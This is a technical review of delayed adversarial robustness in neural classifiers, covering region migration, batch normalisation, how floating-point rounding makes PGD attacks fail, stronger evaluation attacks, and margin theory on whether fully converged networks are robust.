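In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation. Its accuracy under PGD began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched its clean accuracy by 200,000. A fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST images also became more robust after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 epochs with batches of 200 images. The effect also appeared in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet-18 on the ten-class ImageNet subset, and in a small language model trained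 on Shakespeare, where the attack altered the numerical representation of the text.

They used Adam throughout, with no weight decay except in the MNIST experiments. The ℓ∞ limits ranged from 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, to 0.20. PGD took 100 steps of 0.0156 on MNIST but only ten steps of that size on the other data. Ten steps could move a pixel by at most 0.156 from its starting value, which is less than the largest limit of 0.20.

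Humayun and colleagues also looked for a change inside the network that might explain the rise. Each ReLU unit switches on or off at a boundary in the input space. Together, these boundaries divide the space into regions, and the network is a linear function within each region. The network's output bends at the boundaries, so it is almost linear near an image with few of them nearby.

Their measure of this, local complexity, counts the boundaries close to an image:

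1. Pick 25 random directions at right angles to each other, and move a distance of 0.005 both ways along each, which gives 50 points around the image.
2. Feed these points into the first layer, and count the units that are on for some points and off for others.
3. Pass the results to the next layer and count again, and so on through the network.

The count is approximate because each layer distorts the small neighbourhood around the image. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, there was little distortion at radii up to 0.014.

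Averaged over about 1,000 images, local complexity usually fell at the start of training, rose until the network had fitted the training set, and later fell again. The second fall always came before robustness started to improve.

The boundaries move during the second fall but do not vanish. Humayun and colleagues computed their exact positions on a flat slice of the input space through three MNIST training images. Early in training the boundaries were spread across the slice, but late in training they had gathered around the line where the predicted class changes. The paper calls this region migration. It leaves the network linear in large regions around the training images and concentrates the bending near the line between classes.

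Local complexity depends only on the weights and inputs, not on the loss or an attack, so its late fall is separate evidence that the network is still changing when the training log looks flat. However, it doesn't measure the margin, because an image in a large linear region can still be close to the decision boundary if the score is steep. Humayun and colleagues also say they have no theory of why the migration happens or why it happens so late.

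Deeper and wider networks became robust sooner, as did networks trained with larger batches or more correctly labelled data. Adding images with random labels delayed the migration, apparently because the network needed longer to memorise them. Weight decay could hasten or delay the migration, depending on the amount.

### Batch normalisation removes the gains

During training, batch normalisation takes each unit's signal, subtracts its average over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. Image classifiers commonly include it because it makes training faster and more stable.

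When Haldar and colleagues added batch normalisation to their networks and repeated the Adam and K-FAC experiments, robustness no longer improved with training on MNIST or FashionMNIST, and it didn't improve on CIFAR-10 either. Humayun and colleagues report that delayed robustness either did not appear or came much later when they used batch normalisation in a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Local complexity near the images was higher with batch normalisation and fell less in the late phase. In a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet with batch normalisation, it never fell.

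The two groups explain this differently. Haldar and colleagues, who call it an "auxiliary empirical finding" in the journal version, attribute it to a bias of batch-normalised networks towards giving all examples equal margins instead of making the smallest margin as large as possible. Humayun and colleagues argue that batch normalisation keeps the units' boundaries close to the training images, whereas region migration would move them away. Subtracting a unit's average makes its input zero at the middle of the batch, so before the learned shift its boundary runs through the middle of the data.

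Batch normalisation may also explain why late gains of this size went unnoticed for so long. Su and colleagues used it in their VGG networks, and it is standard in ResNets, so these networks' accuracy of about 0% after 400 epochs doesn't contradict the results for networks without batch normalisation.

The results of Papyan and colleagues fit less well. They used batch normalisation in their VGG networks, and ResNets and DenseNets normally have it too, yet the images' average distance from the boundary, measured with DeepFool, still increased. One possible reason is that average distance can increase without more images surviving a PGD attack at a fixed limit. Another is that they used weight decay and lowered the learning rate during training, whereas Haldar and colleagues trained with Adam at its default settings throughout.

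## Are the measured gains real, or have the attacks stopped working?

The largest late gains in robust accuracy probably appear because the attack fails. Once a classifier's logits are far apart, rounding error corrupts the gradient that PGD follows and can eventually erase it, so PGD fails even on images close to the decision boundary. When researchers repeated some of the long training runs and used stronger attacks, almost all of the apparent robustness disappeared on CIFAR-10 and much of it on MNIST. Some late gains survive stronger attacks, mostly at much smaller values of ε.

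### How rounding disables PGD

PGD uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so in exact arithmetic the size of the gradient doesn't matter. On a computer it does, because very small numbers get lost. For an image whose correct class is y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

−(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ p_j·∇z_j

where z is a logit, p is a softmax probability, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. Following this gradient lowers the correct logit through the first term and raises the wrong ones through the second.

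The first term disappears through absorption. Standard software subtracts the largest logit from every logit before computing the softmax, so a confidently correct class contributes e⁰ = 1 to the denominator. A wrong class 17 units behind contributes e^(−17), or about 4 × 10⁻⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^(−17) rounds to exactly 1, so the computed p_y is 1 and the loss is zero. The wrong-class terms remain nonzero because floating-point numbers are spaced much more finely near 0 than near 1.

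The wrong-class terms disappear through underflow, when e^(−gap) is too small for the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens at a gap of about 88, or about 103 if the hardware keeps subnormal numbers, which are extra-small values stored with reduced precision. The whole gradient is then zero. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the absorption thresholds for three common formats:

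| Number format | Absorption begins at a gap of | Underflow begins at a gap of |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (a 16-bit format) | 5.5 | about 88 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | about 88 (103 with subnormals) |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | about 708 (745 with subnormals) |

After absorption, PGD still changes the image, but possibly in a bad direction. Suppose an image has two input values. As they increase, the correct logit rises at rates of 3 and 2, and the only wrong logit rises at rates of 1 and 1. The true gradient points along (1, 1) − (3, 2) = (−2, −1), so PGD should lower both inputs, and a step of size a narrows the gap between the logits by 3a. After absorption, only the wrong logit's gradient, (1, 1), is left. PGD then raises both inputs and widens the gap by 3a, which makes the classifier more confident in the right answer.

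When the gradient underflows to zero, PGD doesn't move the input. In the earlier two-point example, PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15 fooled the classifier with weights (200, 0) on both points. Multiplying the weights by ten leaves the boundary 0.1 from each point but raises the lead from 20 to 200. The 32-bit gradient is now exactly zero, so PGD leaves both points where they started. Measured robust accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, although the two classifiers give the same answer for every input.

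### From Carlini and Wagner to softmax collapse

Carlini and Wagner noticed in 2017 that the cross-entropy gradient could vanish. They replaced the loss with several alternatives, as *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) recounts. The best known is the largest wrong logit minus the correct logit. It contains no exponentials, so neither kind of rounding error affects it.

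Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how badly the vanishing gradient can distort a published test. In one example, they attacked a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, which had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Six versions of PGD with different step sizes and momentum, run at ε = 0.031, all gave a robust accuracy of 78.94%. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD far more effective. AutoAttack, the set of attacks introduced in the same paper, reduced robust accuracy to 40.22%.

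To remove the dependence on scale, they proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other a form of the DLR loss that targets a chosen wrong class. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square, is a random search that uses only the classifier's output scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers from published defence papers. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper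 had reported, and in 13 cases it was more than 10 percentage points lower. One network's robust accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 0% under the full set.

Language classifiers have a similar problem. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that models with extremely high or low confidence appear significantly more robust to attacks, and attributed some of the reported benefits of adversarial training for text to this effect.

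Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that the same rounding also interferes with training, a problem they named softmax collapse. They trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without regularisation. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, because the correct-class gradient had become zero for a large share of the training examples. Collapse began earlier in 32-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit.

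Prieto and colleagues also explain why training tends towards collapse. Once a network fits its training set, the gradient mostly points in a direction that scales up the logits without changing the predictions. They call this naïve loss minimisation. In the two-point example, it is the move from weights of (200, 0) to (400, 0).

### How the logits get so far apart

With ordinary gradient descent, the logits separate too slowly for underflow to occur. In the one-point linear example, the lead grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so with a step size of 1 it takes about 16 million steps to reach the 32-bit absorption threshold. Reaching a lead of 88 would take about 10³⁸ steps. For underflow to occur in a real training run, something must therefore make the lead grow faster.

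Adam is one such source, because it enlarges its steps as the gradient shrinks. Its stability constant, normally 10⁻⁸, limits this enlargement. Barron and colleagues show that with weight decay the lead settles near ln(10⁸), or 18.4, just past the absorption threshold. Without weight decay, the lead keeps rising.

Absorption can itself make the weights grow faster, according to Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *Grokking or Glitching?*. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for the different classes' output weights sum to zero, so the average weight vector stays fixed. Absorption removes only the correct class's gradient, so the average weight vector drifts away from the average feature vector. The features drift in the opposite direction, and the two drifts reinforce each other. Liu and colleagues prove, under assumptions based on neural collapse, that both averages grow exponentially.

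Eventually some examples fall back below the absorption threshold and their correct-class gradients suddenly return. By then Adam has raised its effective step size, so the next update is far too large. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, that update was typically about 50 times the size of the previous epoch's and drove the loss back to the level of random guessing. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed these spikes, even with the weights still stored in 32 bits.

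This drift should make absorption especially harmful to PGD. It gives all the logits a large shared component, so an attack whose objective is only to raise the wrong logits can do so by raising every logit together, which doesn't change the predicted class.

### Retesting delayed robustness

In December 2026, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog combined these findings in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*. They reproduced the late rise reported by Humayun and colleagues, with some help from that group, and then attacked the same networks with stronger methods.

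Their main experiments used fully connected ReLU networks with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images in batches of 200. The PGD attack had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.06 and took ten steps of 0.0156. For comparison they used AutoAttack+, a slightly more expensive version of AutoAttack, and their own ScaledPGD. ScaledPGD multiplies the logits z by a factor s before computing the cross-entropy loss:

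s(z) = min(1, 20 / (largest logit − smallest logit))

For example, logits of 300, 60 and 0 become 20, 4 and 0. The predicted class is the same, but the gap between the top two logits falls from 240 to 16, which restores the gradient.

Scaling logits to a limit of 20 prevents underflow but not absorption. For example, logits of 300, 10 and 0 become 20, 0.67 and 0, and the gap of 19.3 between the top two still causes absorption in 32-bit arithmetic. ScaledPGD can therefore still overestimate robustness on some images, though much less than plain PGD does.

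Van den Beemt and colleagues tested two possible causes of the late rise. For networks trained with cross-entropy, they compared 32-bit with 64-bit arithmetic over a million steps. For networks trained with squared error, where the loss contains no softmax to collapse, they suspected Adam's enlarged steps. Over ten million steps, they compared default Adam with two remedies, a stability constant of 10⁻⁴ and AMSGrad. AMSGrad is a variant that sets its step size from the largest average squared gradient so far, so the steps can't grow as the gradient shrinks.

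They also trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for a million steps, again with ε = 0.06.

| Data and training loss | Optimiser or precision | Late rise under PGD? | Robustness under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squared error | Adam | yes | some |
| MNIST, squared error | Adam with larger constant, or AMSGrad | no | – |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | Adam, 32-bit | yes | some, far less than under PGD |
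| MNIST, cross-entropy | Adam, 64-bit | no | no late rise |
| CIFAR-10, squared error | Adam | small and noisy | almost none |
| CIFAR-10, squared error | AMSGrad | smaller and steadier | almost none |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | Adam, 32-bit | large and sudden | almost none |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | Adam, 64-bit | yes, but later | almost none |

The clearest result is for CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, where ScaledPGD removed nearly all of the measured robustness, although it differs from PGD only in how it scales the logits. So the ResNet's boundary had not moved far enough from the images to matter at this ε. Switching to 64-bit precision only delayed the false gain, because the logits outgrew that format too. Van den Beemt and colleagues attribute such rapid growth to the network's skip connections, which make the variance of the output grow exponentially with depth.

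On MNIST, some robustness survived both AutoAttack+ and ScaledPGD, but only in networks whose training loss had become unstable. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that even these attacks may be missing adversarial examples, but also that the instability may make a network more robust. Each burst of instability came with a sharp increase in dead neurons, which output zero for every training image. That leaves an effectively smaller network, which might be harder to attack.

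Switching to 64 bits on MNIST both stabilises training and repairs the attack, so it doesn't distinguish between these suggestions. In the squared-error runs, AMSGrad prevents the late rise, which shows that Adam's oversized steps cause it. But the paper doesn't explain how those steps make PGD's gradient uninformative when the training loss has no softmax.

The experiments also change how region migration, the late movement of ReLU boundaries away from the training images, should be interpreted. Humayun and colleagues had treated the accompanying fall in local complexity as a sign that the network was reorganising. In the MNIST retests, local complexity fell sharply around the time the loss became unstable, and neurons then started dying. With AMSGrad or 64-bit arithmetic, there was no such fall. The network did change late in training, but in these runs the change was a side effect of numerical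 problems. Runs with other random seeds gave the same pattern.

Collapse doesn't require Adam. With plain stochastic gradient descent and cross-entropy, accuracy under PGD also tended to rise over 20 million steps, along with the number of collapsed examples. With squared error, accuracy under PGD did not rise.

### Late robustness at smaller attack sizes

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a different conclusion a month earlier. They used a version of AutoAttack specifically to rule out false gains, and still found that robustness rose late in training in a residual fully connected network on MNIST, in a ResNet-18 and vision transformers on images, and in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare. Robustness also rose in the Pythia language models, but relatively early in training. For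 the language models, the attack altered the numerical representations of the input tokens.

Fahradyan and colleagues connect the rise to massive activations, a few values inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A large enough value moves the network's internal representation of an input far from the ReLU boundaries, which they prove for a simplified residual network. Being far from those boundaries doesn't guarantee being far from the decision boundary, so the evidence for a link to robustness is experimental.

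In one experiment, setting the GPT model's largest activations to zero cut the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 59.38% to 1.95%, while zeroing the same number of random activations left it at 57.30%. But zeroing the largest activations also cut the model's clean accuracy from 63.48% to 25.98%, and a network damaged that badly may be easy to fool for many reasons. In Pythia 160M, only 6.64% of predictions stayed the same under attack even with no activations zeroed.

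The two groups tested very different attack sizes:

| | Van den Beemt and colleagues | Fahradyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ε on MNIST | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| ε for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.0025 |
| ε for language models | – | 0.01 (GPT), 0.001 (Pythia 160M) |
| Strong attack | AutoAttack+ or ScaledPGD | AutoAttack with fewer steps and queries |

The two CIFAR-10 results use perturbation limits of 0.0025 and 0.06, which differ by a factor of 24. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0025 is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Suppose training increases a typical image's distance from the decision boundary from 0.001 to 0.005. Robust accuracy would rise sharply at 0.0025 but stay at zero at 0.06. Both results could therefore be correct, and the gain could be real but too small to protect against the attacks researchers normally use.

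The two groups' MNIST results hardly conflict, since both found some robustness that survived strong attacks. Fahradyan and colleagues trained their MNIST network with Adam and squared error, one of the combinations that gave van den Beemt and colleagues unstable training and some remaining robustness.

The weaker attack settings might also explain part of the difference. Fahradyan and colleagues ran the gradient-based attacks for 10 steps instead of AutoAttack's usual 100, and limited Square to 2,000 queries instead of 5,000. They used Square only on images, so the language-model results have no gradient-free check. Running the full AutoAttack on both groups' networks across a range of ε would settle much of this. Training Fahradyan and colleagues' networks in 64-bit arithmetic would show whether their massive activations also depend on rounding error.

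### Why batch normalisation removes the gains

If the late gains under PGD come from collapse, slower logit growth would explain why the gains disappear with batch normalisation. Van den Beemt and colleagues give this explanation for ResNets, where normalising the signal after each skip connection stops its variance from building up.

The same reasoning applies to the CIFAR-10 network that Haldar and colleagues trained, which has seven layers and no skip connections. If we ignore biases, increasing every layer's weights by 10% multiplies the logits by 1.1⁷, or almost 2. Batch normalisation cancels most of that growth, because it rescales each layer's signal to a standard size. In the batch-normalised version, only the last normalisation layer's learned scale and the final layer's weights affect the size of the logits. Increasing both by 10% multiplies the logits by 1.21.

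This account also explains why Papyan and colleagues saw images move away from the boundary in networks with batch normalisation. They used DeepFool, which works directly with differences between logits and divides each difference by its gradient. This cancels out the scale of the logits, so DeepFool would detect a real increase in distance but would not detect collapse.

The two earlier explanations, a bias towards equal margins and the position of the ReLU boundaries, both imply that networks without batch normalisation really are more robust after long training. If logit growth is the main cause, networks with and without batch normalisation should be about equally fragile under an attack that ignores scale. In the ResNet-18 results, almost no robustness is left under ScaledPGD, which favours logit growth.

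Layer normalisation, the equivalent in transformers, did not prevent the late gains that Fahradyan and colleagues measured. That would be odd if the gains came from logit growth, so it is a reason to think at least some of them are real.

### Would Haldar and colleagues' gains survive?

Van den Beemt and colleagues didn't retest Haldar and colleagues' networks, so any conclusion about those networks is an inference. All the conditions for collapse were present. Haldar and colleagues kept training with cross-entropy and default Adam long after the loss had fallen almost to zero, and the networks that gained robustness had no batch normalisation. The preprint measured robustness only with a short PGD attack.

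A failing attack could also explain the faster rise with K-FAC, which Haldar and colleagues read as support for their theory. For a confidently classified example, the gradient and the curvature both shrink like e^(−lead), so each Newton step in the one-point example raises the lead by about 1, however small the loss is. The lead would pass the absorption threshold after about 17 steps and the underflow threshold after about 88. K-FAC's damping constant limits its steps, but it should still separate the logits faster than gradient descent does.

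The size of the CIFAR-10 result is another reason for doubt. Haldar and colleagues reported about 60% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, the best model at that limit had 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, using a much larger network and adversarial training with additional data. The leading adversarially trained models on RobustBench have since passed 70%. If the 60% were real, a small convolutional network would have matched the best defences of 2020 after six hours of clean training on one GPU.

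There are also reasons not to dismiss the gains. Without skip connections, the logits may have grown more slowly than in the ResNet-18 that lost nearly all its robustness. Some of the gain on MNIST might survive, as it did in van den Beemt and colleagues' networks. However, their perturbation limit was 0.06, a fifth of the 0.3 at which Haldar and colleagues reported 80%.

Lyu and Li's much smaller gains on MNIST are more credible because they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses logits instead of probabilities and so doesn't break down even when the training loss is 10⁻⁸⁸². The attack still partly depends on scale, but changing its settings didn't alter their results.

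Even if every large gain were false, the margin could still be growing slowly. A shortfall that shrinks like 1/ln t only halves between 1,000 and a million steps. A classifier that is 40% short of the maximum margin at 1,000 steps would still be 20% short at a million, and its margin would have grown by only a third. Robust accuracy at a fixed ε might hardly change. The flat curves from stable 64-bit training on MNIST are therefore compatible with slow convergence of the margin, though they count against the expectation that ordinary training will produce a robust classifier in a practical length of time.

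### How to measure robustness when the loss is near zero

The easiest check is to count how often the attack's gradient is exactly zero, as Croce and Hein did. This detects underflow but can miss absorption, which leaves the gradient non-zero but pointing in the wrong direction. Counting the images whose computed loss is exactly zero detects both. If either count rises along with robust accuracy, the accuracy gain is suspect.

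Changing how software computes the loss can prevent absorption. Barron and colleagues leave the correct class out of the sum of exponentials and compute that class's gradient as the negative sum of the wrong-class gradients. In 32-bit arithmetic, this stays accurate up to a logit gap of about 88. Beyond that, an attack must use a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, such as the DLR loss, or rescale the logits first, as ScaledPGD does.

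A gradient-free attack such as Square can succeed where every gradient is misleading, but its result depends on how long it runs. One defence that Croce and Hein tested made the classifier's output discontinuous. Square reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 20.44% with 5,000 queries, and to 8.0% with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on a sample of 500 images.

FAB and DeepFool estimate each image's distance to the boundary, so during a long training run they can reveal small shifts that testing at a limit of 0.06 would miss. On training images, these distances are also closer to what the margin theorems describe.

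Allowing very large perturbations is a simple test of whether an attack works at all. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. True robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of the most common class, which is about 11% for the MNIST test set. If accuracy under PGD is much higher than that, the attack has failed.

Attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, whereas formal verification gives a lower bound by proving that no permitted change can alter an image's predicted label. Croce and Hein cite an MNIST network, trained to make such proofs easier, with a verified robust accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack gave 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. The bounds are usually much further apart for networks that were not trained for verification. Van den Beemt and colleagues nevertheless suggest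 using α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on the MNIST networks that kept some robustness under strong attacks. Those networks have four layers of 200 units, which is small enough to make the attempt practical.

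## Would a fully converged classifier be robust?

A classifier would not necessarily be robust even if clean training ran until the direction of its weights stopped changing. For a linear classifier, the end point of this training maximizes the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training examples, often by reducing the distance to others. For two-layer ReLU networks on some kinds of data, every possible end point is much less robust than another network that fits the same data. Haldar and colleagues assume that the end point is robust, so these results are directly relevant to their claim that more clean training would solve the problem.

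### One awkward example can cost the others most of their margin

The maximum-margin classifier depends only on the training examples closest to its boundary. The table uses ten training examples, each multiplied by its label, with nine at (3, 1) and the tenth at (−1, 1). A linear classifier without an intercept can separate them, but the tenth is harder to fit because its first coordinate has the opposite sign from the others. The table shows how the classifier changes as gradient descent, starting from zero weights, turns it towards the maximum-margin direction. A negative distance means the example is on the wrong side of the boundary.

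| Direction of the weights | Distance of the nine | Distance of the tenth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.6, 1), after the first step | 3.16 | −0.57 | 2.79 |
| (1, 2), partway | 2.24 | 0.45 | 2.06 |
| (0, 1), maximum margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whether the maximum-margin classifier or the partway classifier is more robust depends on ε. At ε = 0.5, the maximum-margin classifier is robust on all ten examples and the partway classifier on nine. At ε = 1.5, the partway classifier is still robust on nine, but the maximum-margin classifier is robust on none.

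The average falls in this example for a general reason. For weights of length 1, the average signed distance is the dot product of the weights with the average labelled example, so it is largest when the weights point in the same direction as that average. The first gradient step from zero goes in this direction, because at zero weights the gradient of the logistic loss counts every example equally. The average signed distance therefore reaches its maximum after the first step, and later training cannot raise it.

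Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, saw this decline on real data. They trained a logistic regression by gradient descent to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a linearly separable task on which they could compute every distance exactly. The minimum margin rose towards that of the support vector machine. The average margin dropped sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling, on training and test images alike, even after the classifier stopped making training errors. The smallest changes that flipped an answer also became harder to see. Overfitting can't explain this, because the error rate on the test images never rose.

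The same pattern appeared when Wu and Yu trained a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. This evidence is weaker because they could only estimate distances in the networks, by dividing gaps between logits by the steepest gradient found at random nearby points. Their average also counts a misclassified image's distance as positive. This hardly matters for zeros and ones, but their fully connected CIFAR-10 network classified only 54% of images correctly.

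They then added a term to the loss that rewards a larger average margin. In a fully connected MNIST network, the estimated average margin rose from 0.80 to 1.41, and accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack with an ℓ2 limit of 2 rose from 5% to 38%. Clean accuracy fell from 98.2% to 96.0%. Their results for one MNIST convolutional network look less reliable. After ordinary training, it kept 87.5% accuracy under the same attack, which would require an average margin of at least 1.75, but the estimate was 1.01. Another ordinarily trained convolutional network in the paper kept only 22.6%. The margin estimate may have been far too low, or PGD may have been failing, as it does when logits are far apart.

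Wu and Yu point out that the two margins don't conflict on a highly symmetric dataset. When they do conflict, there is less reason to wait for full convergence, because a linear classifier that is still far from its maximum margin may already protect most examples better than the fully converged one would.

### Batch normalisation and the uniform margin

Batch-normalised models may have a different end point, which Haldar and colleagues use to explain why their batch-normalised networks showed no late gains. They cite a 2023 result by Cao and colleagues that batch normalisation biases training towards a uniform margin, where every training example has the same lead. That result covers linear models and two-layer linear convolutional networks.

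If a linear classifier puts every training example at the same distance m from the boundary, no example is farther from the boundary than it would be under the maximum-margin classifier. Because m is also the smallest distance, it can't exceed γ, the largest minimum distance a linear classifier can attain, and the maximum-margin classifier puts every example at least γ away.

The margin can shrink substantially. Suppose two examples, multiplied by their labels, are at (1, 0) and (4, 1). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which puts them 1 and 4 away from the boundary. To give both the same lead, the weights must point along (1, −3), which leaves each only 0.32 away. The negative weight on the second coordinate reduces the second example's lead to match the first's, but it also tilts the boundary closer to both points.

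It is unclear how much of this carries over to image classifiers. A linear model generally can't give all its examples equal leads when there are more examples than input dimensions, and MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A deep network is more flexible, but its boundary isn't flat, so equal leads don't imply equal distances from the boundary.

### A larger parameter margin with a closer boundary

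Training a network enlarges its parameter margin, but robustness depends on the input margin. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable. They still expect robustness, partly because of the boundaries they saw in a toy experiment and partly because of results that treat very wide networks as kernel machines. A kernel machine is a support vector machine that works on a transformed version of the input. But it maximizes distance in the transformed space, so its boundary can still be close to the data in the original input space.

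Vardi and colleagues give an example in which the two margins move in opposite directions. The d training inputs are at right angles to each other, each has length √d, and half have label +1. Both networks they compare have one ReLU neuron per training input, with its weight vector pointing towards that input, and add or subtract the neurons' outputs according to the labels.

In one network, neuron j computes

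[2xⱼ·x/d − 1]₊

Each neuron outputs 1 at its own training input. At the other training inputs, its bias of −1 keeps it off by a wide margin. Changing a training input by less than √d/2 leaves the neurons for the other inputs off, so the change can't flip the classifier's answer.

In the other network, neuron j has half the weight and no bias:

[xⱼ·x/d]₊

This network also scores exactly +1 or −1 on every training input. Its weights and biases are smaller, so its parameter margin is about twice as large. But at each training input, all but one of the neurons are at their switching point. If an attacker adds a small multiple of every input from the opposite class, each of the d/2 neurons for those inputs subtracts a little from the score. A change of length 2√2 (about 2.83) takes the score from +1 to −1.

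With 3,072 input values, as in CIFAR-10, √d/2 is 27.7. An input change only a tenth as long is therefore enough to change the prediction of the network with twice the parameter margin. The bias that makes the other network more robust also lengthens its weight vector without increasing any lead, which lowers its parameter margin. The example shows that maximizing the parameter margin can conflict with robustness, but not that training ends at the fragile network.

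### When every KKT point is fragile

Training a homogeneous network leads towards KKT points of the parameter-margin problem, so Vardi and colleagues studied all of them at once. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained on m inputs of length √d, with at least a fixed share c of the inputs in each class. It also requires the inputs to be nearly at right angles:

m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1))

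where p is the largest absolute dot product between two different training inputs. For every KKT point, there is then a single vector z, proportional to the sum of the training inputs multiplied by their labels, that flips the answer on every training example. The attacker subtracts z from the positive examples and adds it to the negative ones. Its length is at most of order √(d/(c²m)).

A robust network exists for the same data. Like the robust network above, it uses one neuron per example and a negative bias, and changing any of its answers requires a perturbation of order √d. When there are about as many examples as dimensions and the dot products stay bounded, √d is also roughly the length of an input, while the length of z stays bounded as d grows.

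The proof starts from the KKT condition that each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, each example's margin must come mostly from its own terms in these sums, so the neurons' weights together have a substantial component along every example. Vardi and colleagues first show that every training example has a margin of exactly 1. They then move a positive example by −z. The neurons that raise the score respond no more strongly than before, and those that lower it reduce the score by at least 2 in total, so the score ends at −1 or below.

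The attack needs only a small perturbation because its effect on the score grows faster than its length. If the attacker adds equal small amounts of m vectors at right angles to each other, the effect grows like m, but the length grows only like √m. The effects accumulate over training examples here, rather than over pixels as Goodfellow and colleagues described.

The condition on m is severe. In 3,072 dimensions, the theorem covers up to 1,024 training examples if the inputs are exactly at right angles. If the inputs are random, the largest dot product between two of them is typically more than 100, so the theorem covers fewer than ten examples. An extension allows larger datasets only if the examples with the smallest lead meet the same condition.

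In experiments, the effect held well beyond the range the theorem covers. Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random inputs with random labels, using up to d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 for 1,000 dimensions. They steadily raised the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the examples then had leads within 10% of the smallest. A change far shorter than √d along a single direction flipped the classification of all these examples, and widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. Rounding error is unlikely to have distorted this test, because the test moves the inputs along a fixed direction and doesn't use the gradient of a vanishing loss.

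### Clustered data and unseen examples

Real images of the same class resemble each other, unlike inputs at right angles. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, therefore assume k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles. Each example is its cluster's centre plus normally distributed noise, and all examples in a cluster have the same label. The training set must have at least k·(ln d)² examples and can have many more than d.

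They prove that every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but that a small change to the inputs flips nearly all of those classifications. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a change of order √(d/k) is enough. Flipping the classifications of a robust network with one neuron per cluster would require a change longer than √d/8. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, would also be robust if the clusters were tight, so the fragility comes from the trained network, not the data.

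The harmful change is again the same for every input, apart from its sign, and it works on every network that training might reach. Researchers have seen both effects in practice, where one change can often fool a network on many images and a change made for one network often fools another.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, suggested what these fragile networks look like. With small starting weights, they conjectured, a ReLU network learns only two directions, which are the sum of the positive cluster centres and the sum of the negative ones. If the K centres have length 1 and are at right angles, such a network gives a score of 1 at every positive centre. Now move an input from there by a distance t against all the positive centres and towards all the negative ones, in equal amounts. The score becomes

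1 − t·√K

so the answer flips at t = 1/√K. Two centres are √2 apart, so no classifier can protect all of them beyond half that distance, about 0.71. With ten clusters the averaging network's limit is 0.32, and with 100 it is 0.10.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture for a network in which only the first layer is trained. Unlike the KKT theorems, their result applies after a finite number of steps. The neurons line up with the averages after roughly 1/η steps, where η is the step size, and stay aligned for a number of steps that grows exponentially with √k, up to logarithmic factors. During that period the network is accurate on clean inputs but fragile. In this model, further training therefore doesn't fix the decision boundary, and by the theorem of Frei and colleagues the limit of training is fragile too.

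The constants in these theorems are too large for the theorems to apply to images of ordinary size. When the noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, Frei and colleagues' condition requires about 1.4 million input dimensions for even two clusters. If the clusters are much tighter and their centres are exactly at right angles, the condition allows nine clusters in 3,072 dimensions. Li and colleagues require the input dimension d to be of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. Ignoring the constant, that is ten billion dimensions for ten clusters.

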